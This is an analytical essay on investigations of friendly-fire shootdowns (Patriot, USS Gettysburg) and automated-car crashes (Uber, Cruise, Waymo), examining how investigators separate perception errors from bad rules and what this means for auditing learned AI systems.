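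The board attributed the missing IFF reply partly to the aircraft and partly to the battery. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout the engagement, so the missing Mode 4 reply suggested a problem on the Tornado. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's Mode 4 equipment before engine start and found it working. An RAF Regiment missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had not logged a fault either. But the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had replied to any challenge during the mission. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off, accidentally or deliberately. The board was firm that the IFF had a fault, and it considered a power supply failure the most likely cause. Investigators had found that certain power failures might not show up in the cockpit.

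The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board believed this might have made the codes harder to obtain. Without the equipment, the crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace. With that picture, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a working IFF.

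The board concluded that a Mode 4 IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement, which makes the missing reply a but-for cause. It concluded only that the missing Mode 1 codes increased the probability of the accident. That caution seems right, because if a power failure had silenced the Tornado's transponder in every mode, loading the codes would have made the battery safer for other aircraft but would not have protected the Tornado.

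The board also thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training focused on generic threats and gave too little attention to threats specific to Iraq and to recognising false alarms. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) quotes a Patriot platoon leader who complained that so much happens at once in simulated air battles that "all it trains you to do is just react".

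The Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights for a return to base. Those procedures might have sent the aircraft by another route if planners had accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions and likely arcs of fire. Another procedure covered aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the failure, and the board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

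US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, and it blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*. The British board agreed that the crew had complied, but it counted the rules of engagement among the causes because they were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft. A finding of compliance is good evidence that the operators did not cause the harm by breaking the rules, but it does not show whether the fault was in the information they received or in the rules they applied to it.

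### Sorting the board's eight factors

The board listed eight contributory factors without ranking or grouping them. The table below groups them into perception errors, specification errors and organisational failures.

| Contributory factor | Closest kind | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile criteria | Specification | The criteria produced a wrong label, which is a perception error |
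| Rules of engagement for such missiles | Specification | The rules did harm only because the label was wrong |
| Firing doctrine and crew training | Specification | Trust in the system also affected the crew's own estimate |
| Battery operating on its own | Organisation | The crew lacked information as a result |
| No Mode 1 codes in the battery | Perception | Poor communications may explain the missing codes |
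| Fault in the Tornado's IFF | Perception | The fault was in the target, not in the system that fired |
| Routes and airspace control | Organisation | None |
| Orders and instructions to aircrew | Organisation | None |

Only the last two rows are straightforward, and they concern the people who planned the flight, not the system that fired.

The criteria are the hardest to categorize because they were a written specification of how to perceive. They also contained an assumption about how common different threats were. Criteria that cover every anti-radiation missile in the world make sense for a battery that might face any of them. Over Kuwait in 2003, they gave weight to missiles that Iraq was not known to have, which amounts to a wrong base rate. An investigator could therefore record the same criteria as a bad rule, a bad label or a bad forecast of the threat. In all three cases the repair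 is to rewrite the criteria for the theatre, so the choice of category matters less here than it would for a faulty radar.

Firing doctrine combines two instructions that affect different parts of the decision. "Engage early" limits how much evidence a crew will wait for. In the last section the battery could only fire or hold, but a real crew can also watch the track for another 20 seconds, and this instruction rules that out. It may be right against a salvo of fast missiles, when a late shot is useless. Under "trust the system", the crew are supposed to adopt the computer's estimate as their own, and if they do, their approval of the launch adds almost nothing to the evidence.

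The repairs that followed depended partly on what the RAF had the authority to change, so inferring the causes from them would overstate the transponder's role. The ministry's published recommendations included research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry added an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a change to the Tornado so that the cockpit warning would work in all failure modes. The RAF could order those changes itself but could not rewrite an American missile system's criteria or rules of engagement, so the board recommended sending its full report to the two US boards and having British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did.

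### The F/A-18 and the trust placed in automation

On 2 April 2003, eleven days after the Tornado was lost, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) recalls this loss in its account of later shootdowns. Patriot had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, whereas it had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have corrected the second error, so the two losses together suggest a problem broader than the poor definition of one class.

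A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, looked for that broader cause and published a summary of its findings in January 2005. It judged that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That protocol might be necessary under heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to a war in which Iraq fired few missiles and many coalition aircraft were flying. The task force also found that IFF had performed poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that Patriot batteries received too little information from other air-defence systems. It called for more operator oversight and control.

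That recommendation will help only if the operators have something to judge by. The crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire, but they were looking at a symbol that the software had chosen and that they had been trained to trust. Their battery also had poor links to the rest of the force. A second judgement reduces error when it draws on different evidence or applies a different standard, and the crew had little means of doing either. The task force's diagnosis also supports Hawley's view that the reprimand after the F/A-18 loss was unwarranted.

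The task force's finding places part of the fault in the mismatch between the system's design and the conditions it was used in, rather than in the individual engagement. An unchanged protocol could be right for one war and wrong for the next. The designers, or the commanders who deployed the system, had assumed the wrong mix of missiles and aircraft, but the designers had not necessarily specified the wrong tradeoff between missing a missile and hitting a friendly aircraft.

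### USS Gettysburg

On paper, the crew of the Gettysburg had better equipment than the Patriot crews of 2003. The ship commanded the air defence of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts. It was a cruiser of the same class as USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Shukla notes that everyone involved had Mode 5 IFF and Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft automatically share their positions and identities.

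On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the carrier's aircraft flew their group's first strike on Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the crews expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. According to Seck, this surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. Link 16 had gone down for about three hours that evening. By the end of the night, observers on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, but several were still on their way back.

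Several simultaneous problems then made it harder for the cruiser's crew to identify aircraft. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes a change of shift in the combat information centre, the room where the crew track contacts and decide what to engage. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the main search radar's coverage. The ship's IFF malfunctioned, and so did the radar of the early-warning aircraft overhead. Two F/A-18s on their landing approach appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

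Gettysburg fired one missile at each aircraft, about 40 seconds apart by Shukla's account. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit. The second jet's pilot accelerated and manoeuvred, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. Someone had called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but Seck reports that the battle watch captain, who could have overruled the cruiser, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

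Shukla reports that the IFF system averaged eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the week before the shootdown, when there should have been none. In the last five hours the system failed and had to be reset five times. Nobody reported the failures up the chain of command, although standing orders required fully working IFF. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the faults as out-of-date IFF data on the display, missing Mode 5 returns, and IFF data that did not match the tracks shared by other ships and aircraft. The sailors on watch at the time did not know the system was failing. The Navy later found that the software problem behind the IFF trouble also affected other ships, and it spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that links the ships' radars, computers and missiles.

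Investigators described the crew as acting on an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The crew in the invented example make the same mistake when they assume that 2 per cent of friends fail to reply, since the true figure is far higher. Each of the eleven faults a day might have lasted seconds or hours, so nobody can calculate from that figure what share of friendly aircraft went unidentified or how likely a silent contact was to be hostile. But a team that knew about the faults would have had good reason to give little weight to a contact's silence. They would also have had reason not to treat the second silent contact as fresh evidence of an attack, since one fault aboard the cruiser could hide the identity of every aircraft.

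The engagement rule made the false belief more dangerous. Station HYPO gives Eyer's account that the ships, when under attack, were ordered to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". That rule can be sensible when IFF is reliable, because nearly every friend will identify itself, but when IFF is failing it permits a crew to fire on friends. The harm required both broken identification and a rule that depended on identification working. Shukla's remedy is to change the rule when the equipment degrades. The group operated by "command by negation", under which subordinates act on their own authority unless a superior stops them. Shukla argues that this suits a force whose systems all work, and that known faults in IFF and data links called for tighter control. A rule that does not vary with the state of the sensors is arguably misspecified, even if it is right when they work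 normally.

Eyer also gives a more detailed account of what went wrong inside the ship. He writes that at least one operator had earlier received a valid Mode 5 reply from the aircraft, but the crew then shut down part of the radar for the helicopter, and when they detected the jet again they labelled it a missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer says the command software was known to hold up Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic-warfare reports. He wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on people who knew parts of the story, so these details are leads for an investigator rather than established facts. The Navy later acknowledged a fleet-wide IFF software fault, which makes his account more plausible.

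### How the Navy judged the captain

The investigation concluded that the captain's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Task & Purpose and in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. TWZ has "responsible" instead of "reasonable", which is probably a transcription error and doesn't affect the argument about causes.

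Investigators judged the decision wrong by the standard of the "totality of information available" to the captain. They also found that he had low situational awareness and that the team in the combat information centre could not help him regain it. Information can be available on a ship without reaching the person who gives the order, and the verdict covers both what the captain knew and what he could have known. By contrast, Central Command had cleared the Patriot crew in 2003 by asking whether they had followed the rules. An inquiry using the Navy's standard might still have cleared them, because their battery had poor communications and therefore far less information available.

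"Reasonable" and "prudent" also leave room for two different criticisms. They could mean that the captain should have realised the contacts were friendly aircraft, which is a criticism of the estimate, or that the captain should have waited given real doubt, which is a criticism of the decision threshold. The public evidence mostly supports the first. The crew had tagged friendly jets as unknown, believed that the friendly aircraft had landed, and then mistook the contacts for cruise missiles like those the Houthis had fired earlier. Someone confident that a cruise missile is approaching the ship will fire at almost any sensible threshold. If the captain was in doubt, though, the threshold mattered too, and many of the conclusions are redacted in the released version of the investigation.

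Task & Purpose also quotes a finding that watch teams across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to apply "formal forceful backup", the duty to speak up and insist when a superior is making a mistake. The admiral in charge should also have stopped the second shot. These are organisational failures that practice might have prevented. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a planned ten-day group exercise had shrunk to two. Its crew had not taken part in planning the strike, and Shukla writes that they had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, without the plan for the defending fighters.

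Short official summaries were more one-sided. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, but lists the IFF malfunction a few paragraphs later. The passage of the investigation that TWZ quotes, however, includes the deficient condition of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the decision. Central Command's announcement on the Tornado had the opposite bias, naming the transponder but omitting the criteria, the rules and the training. A database of such incidents compiled from press releases would classify the Tornado case as equipment failure and the Gettysburg case as human error, although in both cases people acted on a wrong identification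 after faulty equipment had failed to supply the right one.

### Visual identification, and two recent losses

A person who looks directly at a target can still misidentify it. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The F-15 pilots had challenged the helicopters by IFF without getting a satisfactory reply, partly because the helicopters were using the wrong Mode 1 code for that airspace. The pilots then flew past in daylight to look at the helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi Hinds. Air Force investigators also found that controllers aboard a radar aircraft had information about the Black Hawks but did not intervene. No computer had labelled the helicopters hostile, so the misidentification did not depend on automation. But the pilots already had reason from the IFF check to think the helicopters were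 not friendly, and that expectation may have affected what they saw.

Public statements do not yet establish what caused two losses of U.S. fighters in 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences for the loss of three F-15Es in March, but The Aviationist relayed reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired, and New Lines Magazine asked whether the fault lay in the jets' transponders or with whoever received the replies. An F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports only a preliminary assessment, which cites "incorrect targeting". That is now the Pentagon's standard term for all friendly fire, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026).

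### What the inquiries can teach about learned goals

None of the weapons in these inquiries had a learned goal. Engineers wrote Patriot's classification criteria, commanders issued the rules of engagement, and people ordered or approved the shots at the Tornado and at the F/A-18s over the Red Sea. Investigators therefore had no need to examine whether Patriot had learned the wrong goal or whether Gettysburg's captain meant to hit the carrier's jets. The inquiries contain no example of goal misgeneralization and no method for detecting a proxy goal. Their emphasis on identification, rules and training is not evidence that goal faults will be rare in learned systems, because these weapons could not have had such faults.

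The inquiries show how missing information can be treated as evidence of a threat, and training could produce the same result. If engineers train a classifier in a simulation where every friendly transponder works, it will probably learn that silence means an enemy and misclassify a real friendly aircraft whose transponder has lost power. Patriot's programmers deliberately included the lack of a reply in their criteria, so the British board could find it and object. Nobody would have written that rule into the trained classifier, so engineers would have to discover it by testing the classifier on friendly aircraft that don't reply.

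Gettysburg also suggests that a trained controller's goal may not be at fault even if its internal data distinguished aircraft from missiles and it fired anyway. People elsewhere in the strike group had enough information to recognise the F/A-18s, and if Eyer is right, so did operators on the cruiser. The ship fired because the captain either did not receive that information or was not persuaded by it, not because he had the wrong goal. Similarly, one part of a neural network could classify the target correctly without influencing the part that chooses the action. An investigator who finds a correct classification therefore has to show that it reached the part that chooses the action before blaming the goal.

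The British board's access to the reasons for the shootdown is the hardest part of its inquiry to reproduce for an autonomous system. The board could read the criteria that the Tornado's descent had met, compare them with the threat from Iraq and say what should have been different. The hypothetical controller that fires at anything fast and descending would have shot down the same aircraft for much the same reason, but its engineers would have no list of criteria to read and no crew to ask.

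## How crash investigators separated perception from design in automated driving

An automated car chooses its own actions, and its software usually records what it detected, predicted and planned. In the United States, these records have helped explain why an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, why a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a street in 2023, and why Waymo robotaxis drove past stopped school buses in 2025.

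In these cases, a finding of "design fault" can refer to either of two problems. A bad design choice about how the software interprets sensor data produces perception errors, while a bad choice about what the car does with that interpretation is a misspecified objective.

### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a street in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph, with an employee behind the wheel to supervise. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the car's data.

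The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of that type of object, such as following the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary.

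| Seconds before impact | What the car recorded | Perception error | Design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; label is "vehicle" | Wrong class | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; label is "other", predicted to stay still | Class unknown, wrong path | Treat unknown objects as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Label alternates between "vehicle" and "other"; path alternates between staying still and following the next lane | Unstable class, wrong path | Discard motion history at each change |
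| 2.6 to 2.5 | Label is "bicycle"; path is first stationary, then along the next lane | Wrong path | Discard history; assume bicycles follow the lane |
| 1.5 | Label is "other", stationary and partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around her to the right | Wrong path | Treat unknown objects as stationary |
| 1.2 | Label is "bicycle", fully in the car's path; software recognises an emergency | None that matters; the predicted collision is real | Suppress braking for one second |
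| 0.2 | Collision still predicted; car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | None that matters | Brake hard only if that would prevent the crash |

Investigators can identify the perception errors by comparing the recorded labels and predicted paths with what the woman was and where she went. The car reported no sensor failures, and it tracked her until the crash. To identify the design choices, investigators rely largely on knowing how the software worked. The data show that the predicted path went back to "stationary" after a change of label, but an investigator has to know the design to tell that this was a rule and not a bug.

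That rule made a labelling problem fatal. The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane, and a record of her positions would have shown this whatever label the software gave her. Instead, each time the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. The plan it formed 1.5 seconds before impact would have steered the car to the right, the direction she was walking.

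NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, states that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. But the software's labels and predicted paths were separate outputs, and the missing allowance explains the path better than the label. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, but it could still use their observed speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them pedestrians. A stable, correct label might therefore have been enough to predict her path, and so might a rule that kept her tracking history when the label changed. Uber later changed how the software handled that history. It also reran the crash data through newer software, which braked in time, but that version contained too many changes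 to show which one mattered.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly predicted a collision, so the car's response from then on depended on how it was designed to act. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 metres per second cubed. If preventing a crash required more than these limits allowed, the software held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator at the start of this delay.

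The one-second delay probably affected how hard the car hit her more than whether it did. Starting from no braking, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and it had only 1.2. A calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking immediately within those limits would have slowed the car from 43 mph to about 35 at impact, compared with the actual 39. The limits were also a choice, since Tempe police calculated that the car could have slowed by an average of 9 metres per second squared on that road.

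Uber told investigators that it had suppressed braking to avoid false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. It accepted more missed emergencies in exchange for fewer false alarms, the same tradeoff involved in setting a battery's decision threshold, and relied on the operator to catch what the software missed. That could be reasonable with an attentive operator, but this one had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked up about one second before impact. The rule suppressing braking therefore depended on a false assumption about the operator, much as the engagement rule on the Gettysburg depended on working IFF.

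After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at 25 mph or less, so the original worry about false alarms could still have been justified at 45 mph.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the operator's failure to monitor the road and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. The statement does not mention the changing labels or the suppressed braking. The software's limitations appear among the findings, as risks that Uber had not managed adequately. The board reasoned that a developmental system will fail and that safety depends on the safeguards around it. This is sensible safety policy, but someone who read only the probable cause would not learn that the software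 had discarded the woman's motion history.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. In its summary of the findings, Cruise states that its car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before they collided. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, pieced together a fuller timeline from Exponent's redacted report and found that the accurate tracking did not last. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi stopped tracking her 0.9 seconds after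 the first impact, then detected her intermittently, and last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before hitting her.

Koopman questions what the car did even while its tracking was good. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. The prediction was correct, so this was not a perception error. But California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, and a slower car would have had more time when she came back. The software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it was not designed to consider that possibility.

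The woman entered the robotaxi's lane about 21 feet ahead of the car, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. According to Exponent's analysis, braking at that moment would have avoided the collision, but the car did not send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before impact. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the car is judged as a machine with superior reactions or against a human driver, who could not have responded so quickly. Koopman criticises Exponent for switching between these two standards.

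When the car did brake, it was responding to occupied space in front of it, which Cruise's design presumed might be a person. This default partly made up for the lost track. Uber's software instead treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

After the impact, however, the car recorded a side collision. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian* quotes Exponent's explanation that the lidar sensors used for collision detection could detect only the woman's raised leg just before impact. Because of a mapping error, the car also failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane, which Exponent considered a contributing factor. Carrier Management (2024) lists both errors, along with the failure to detect where the woman was. The car began to pull over 0.05 seconds after stopping.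 It might have gone as far as 100 feet, but one wheel was spinning against the woman's legs, and the software stopped the car in response to the wheel slip.

### The collision classifier or the rule to pull over

According to Cruise, the car pulled over "instead of an emergency stop" because it had classified the collision as a side impact. A correct classification would therefore have prevented the dragging, which makes this perception error a but-for cause.

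Koopman argues that the car should not have moved based on that label. The car had recently tracked a pedestrian a few feet away, recorded her collision with another car, and then lost track of her. It had also just braked for something it treated as a possible person. Koopman concludes that no car should move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath, is unambiguous. At the least, it should wait briefly for remote staff to look. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds of the impact, and one of them reported seeing the woman flung onto the hood, but the car was already moving.

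A robotaxi that stops in its lane blocks traffic and may cause another crash, which is a reason to pull over. Cruise had drawn heavy criticism for cars stranded in the street, and Koopman accepts that this may have influenced the design. But driving on with someone underneath is far worse than blocking a lane needlessly for a few seconds. Suppose it is 9,999 times as bad, to use an invented ratio. By the threshold formula, the car should then stay still whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 1 in 10,000. A side-impact label would need to be almost perfectly reliable to bring the chance below that, and the label was least reliable when a person was against or under the car, hidden from many of its sensors.

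Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. That estimate helps in assessing the danger to the public, but it is of little use in judging the rule, which applies only after a collision, when someone is far more likely to be under the car than on an average mile.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) confirms that the car wrongly classified the collision as lateral, but leaves unclear whether the rule was also at fault. It describes a single "Collision Detection Subsystem" that both detects a collision and selects the response. The remedy is an update to that subsystem, with which the car "would have remained stationary". Cruise could have achieved this with a better classifier, a more cautious rule or both, and the report does not specify which. If Cruise improved only the classifier, another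 misclassification could cause the same movement. The rule deserves stronger criticism than the classifier, because Cruise could have made the car wait without first solving the harder problem of detecting a person hidden beneath it.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly failed to stay stopped. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on while its signals were still on.

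Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way.

This chain includes both a prediction and a rule. The feature had existed before the August release without causing this behaviour, so restoring the old prediction method would probably have stopped it. Waymo instead changed the priority, so that keeping clear of other vehicles no longer outranked staying still for a school bus. That was the better repair because a car should not drive past a school bus while the stop arm is out, even if the car really is in the bus's way. The old priority was therefore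 wrong however accurate the prediction was, but it did no visible harm until another part of the software changed.

The recall filing gives Waymo's own explanation, which covers only some of the incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and reported no collisions. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes a school transport official in Austin, Texas, who said some cars did not stop at all, which fits the recall's explanation less well. The Austin district also complained of five violations after Waymo told it on 5 November that the fix was in place. Waymo did not finish updating its fleet until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software.

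A later incident has a different explanation. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, who replied "No". The car then drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

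This car stopped for a bus and then passed it too soon, after a person gave it a wrong answer about the signals. To a bystander, this would look the same as the behaviour in the recall, but the recalled cars moved because they calculated that they were in the way. Changing the priority between clearing the way and staying still would not correct the wrong answer.

The NTSB's preliminary account does not give a probable cause or what the car's software had estimated about the signals before it asked the remote assistant. If the software was unsure, the perception error came from the assistant's answer. If it had already detected active signals with high confidence, the fault lay in a rule that let one remote answer override that detection. Waymo said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that it had worked with the district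 to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. This suggests the company was looking at how its cars recognise the signals, but it does not establish that they had misread any.

The causes of the later incidents have not yet been determined. On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the violations had occurred after the fix was supposedly complete, and the agency will examine both the fix and the causes of the later violations. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026), though part of that period was the summer holiday, when few school buses run.

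### What separate modules make visible

Investigators could separate perception from design because all three companies had divided the driving task into parts. In a *modular* system, one part detects and labels objects, another predicts their paths, and another plans the car's movements. Each part passes its output to the next in a form that engineers can read and store, such as "bicycle, travelling in the left lane".

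These outputs are useful evidence because the next module acts on them. Uber's planner responded to the objects and paths that the earlier modules supplied. When the record shows a path that stays out of the car's lane, an investigator can see both the error and the input that led the planner to carry on. The investigator can then ask whether the planner's response would have been right if that input had been true. For most of the last five seconds before the Tempe crash, it would have been, so the fault was in the earlier modules. But 1.2 seconds before impact, the input was true in the respect that mattered, and the car still did not brake.

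This method can trace a failure to a module but not to a cause inside it. Records from the Tempe crash show that the software's label for the woman changed several times, but not why, because the reasons lay inside the classifier. Cruise's recall filing identifies the wrong classification, but the same subsystem also chose the response, so knowing that Cruise updated it doesn't tell us which function changed. A boundary between modules can also cause harm. Uber's software had measured the woman's earlier positions, but its rule for passing information from classification to prediction discarded them.

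### When one network steers from camera images

In an *end-to-end* system, a single neural network turns camera images into steering and braking commands. Developers often train it to imitate recordings of human drivers. The network has no hand-written rule for discarding an object's history, and it may learn to use details that a modular design would lose between parts. It may also learn to ignore those details, and there would be no written rule showing that it does.

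Suppose such a network had been driving in Tempe. The woman became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, so investigators could attribute the car's failure to respond earlier to what the camera could capture at night. For the last two seconds, they would have images that showed her and commands that did not stop the car. This evidence would fit several explanations. The network might have failed to distinguish her from the background, or predicted that she would wait. It might also have represented her path correctly but learned to brake too late, perhaps because the drivers it imitated seldom met anyone crossing there.

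Engineers can try to recover the missing steps from the network's internal activity, for example by training a second model to detect whether a pedestrian is present from that activity. They would still have to show that this information affected what the network did, as with the battery's trained controller. Some developers train a driving network to output labelled objects alongside its commands. This produces a log like Uber's, but it is weaker evidence unless the steering depends on those labels.

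The objective is also harder to inspect. Investigators could find Uber's one-second suppression in the design and learn that the company had added it because it feared false alarms. An end-to-end network also trades off needless braking against missed hazards, but that tradeoff comes from training and does not appear in any single setting. Engineers would have to measure it over many test scenes, as they would a battery's criterion. If the network braked too late, they could not correct a single priority the way Waymo did. They would have to retrain the network or add a separate check on its commands, then test whether its other behavior had changed.

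## How accident investigation methods classify causes

Investigators of the Tempe and San Francisco crashes worked from each car's recorded labels and plans. Safety engineers also have general methods for tracing the causes of accidents in chemical plants, aircraft and cars. Only some of these methods let investigators record whether a system misjudged its situation or followed a bad rule.

### Fault trees and Why-Because Analysis

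A fault tree starts from one harmful event, such as an air defense battery shooting down a friendly aircraft, and works backwards. The analyst lists what could cause that event, then joins these causes with an AND gate if all of them must occur or an OR gate if any one is enough. The analyst breaks down each cause in the same way until only basic events remain, such as a failed power supply. The output is a list of *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the harm. If the analyst knows how likely each basic event is, the tree also gives a probability for the harm.

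In a fault tree for the Tornado lost in 2003, one branch would be "no valid IFF reply", which requires silence in both Mode 1 and Mode 4. A Mode 4 fault and missing Mode 1 codes together form one cut set. A power failure that silences every mode is a cut set on its own, and an analyst who overlooks it will badly underestimate the risk. Suppose each mode is silent on 2 flights in 100 (an invented figure). If the silences are independent, both modes fail together on 4 flights in 10,000. If a shared power supply causes half of each mode's silences, both fail on at least 1 flight in 100, or 25 times as often. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the Tornado loss, McCarthy (2013) lists the assumption of independence among the main weaknesses of probabilistic risk assessment.

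Fault trees work best for parts that break. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that when software causes a loss, it has usually done exactly what its developers intended, and the intended behaviour was unsafe. An analyst could still add "missile criteria match a descending friendly aircraft" to the tree as a basic event, but it would have no failure rate, because the criteria match every time an aircraft descends that way. An analyst looking for broken parts might also never think to include it.

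Why-Because Analysis, which Peter Ladkin developed at Bielefeld University, starts from the facts of an accident. For each proposed link, the analyst asks whether the second event would still have occurred without the first, with everything else as similar as possible. If not, the first is a but-for cause, and the analyst draws an arrow from it to the second. The analyst also checks whether the causes found so far would together have been enough to produce the event. The resulting graph traces the harm back to its remote conditions. In the Tornado case, the analyst would draw an arrow from the missing Mode 4 reply to the wrong classification, but might not draw one from the missing Mode 1 codes, given the possible power failure.

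The graph doesn't distinguish estimates from rules, so the analyst has to read each entry to see which it is. Testing one factor at a time can also miss two real faults. In an invented example, the radar evidence supports a 0.3 chance that an object is hostile, but a faulty estimator outputs 0.8. The designers wanted the battery to fire above a threshold of 0.7, but someone set it to 0.2. The battery still fires if the analyst corrects only the estimator, because 0.3 is above 0.2, or only the threshold, because 0.8 is above 0.7. Neither fault alone is a but-for cause, so the analyst will find them only by correcting both together.

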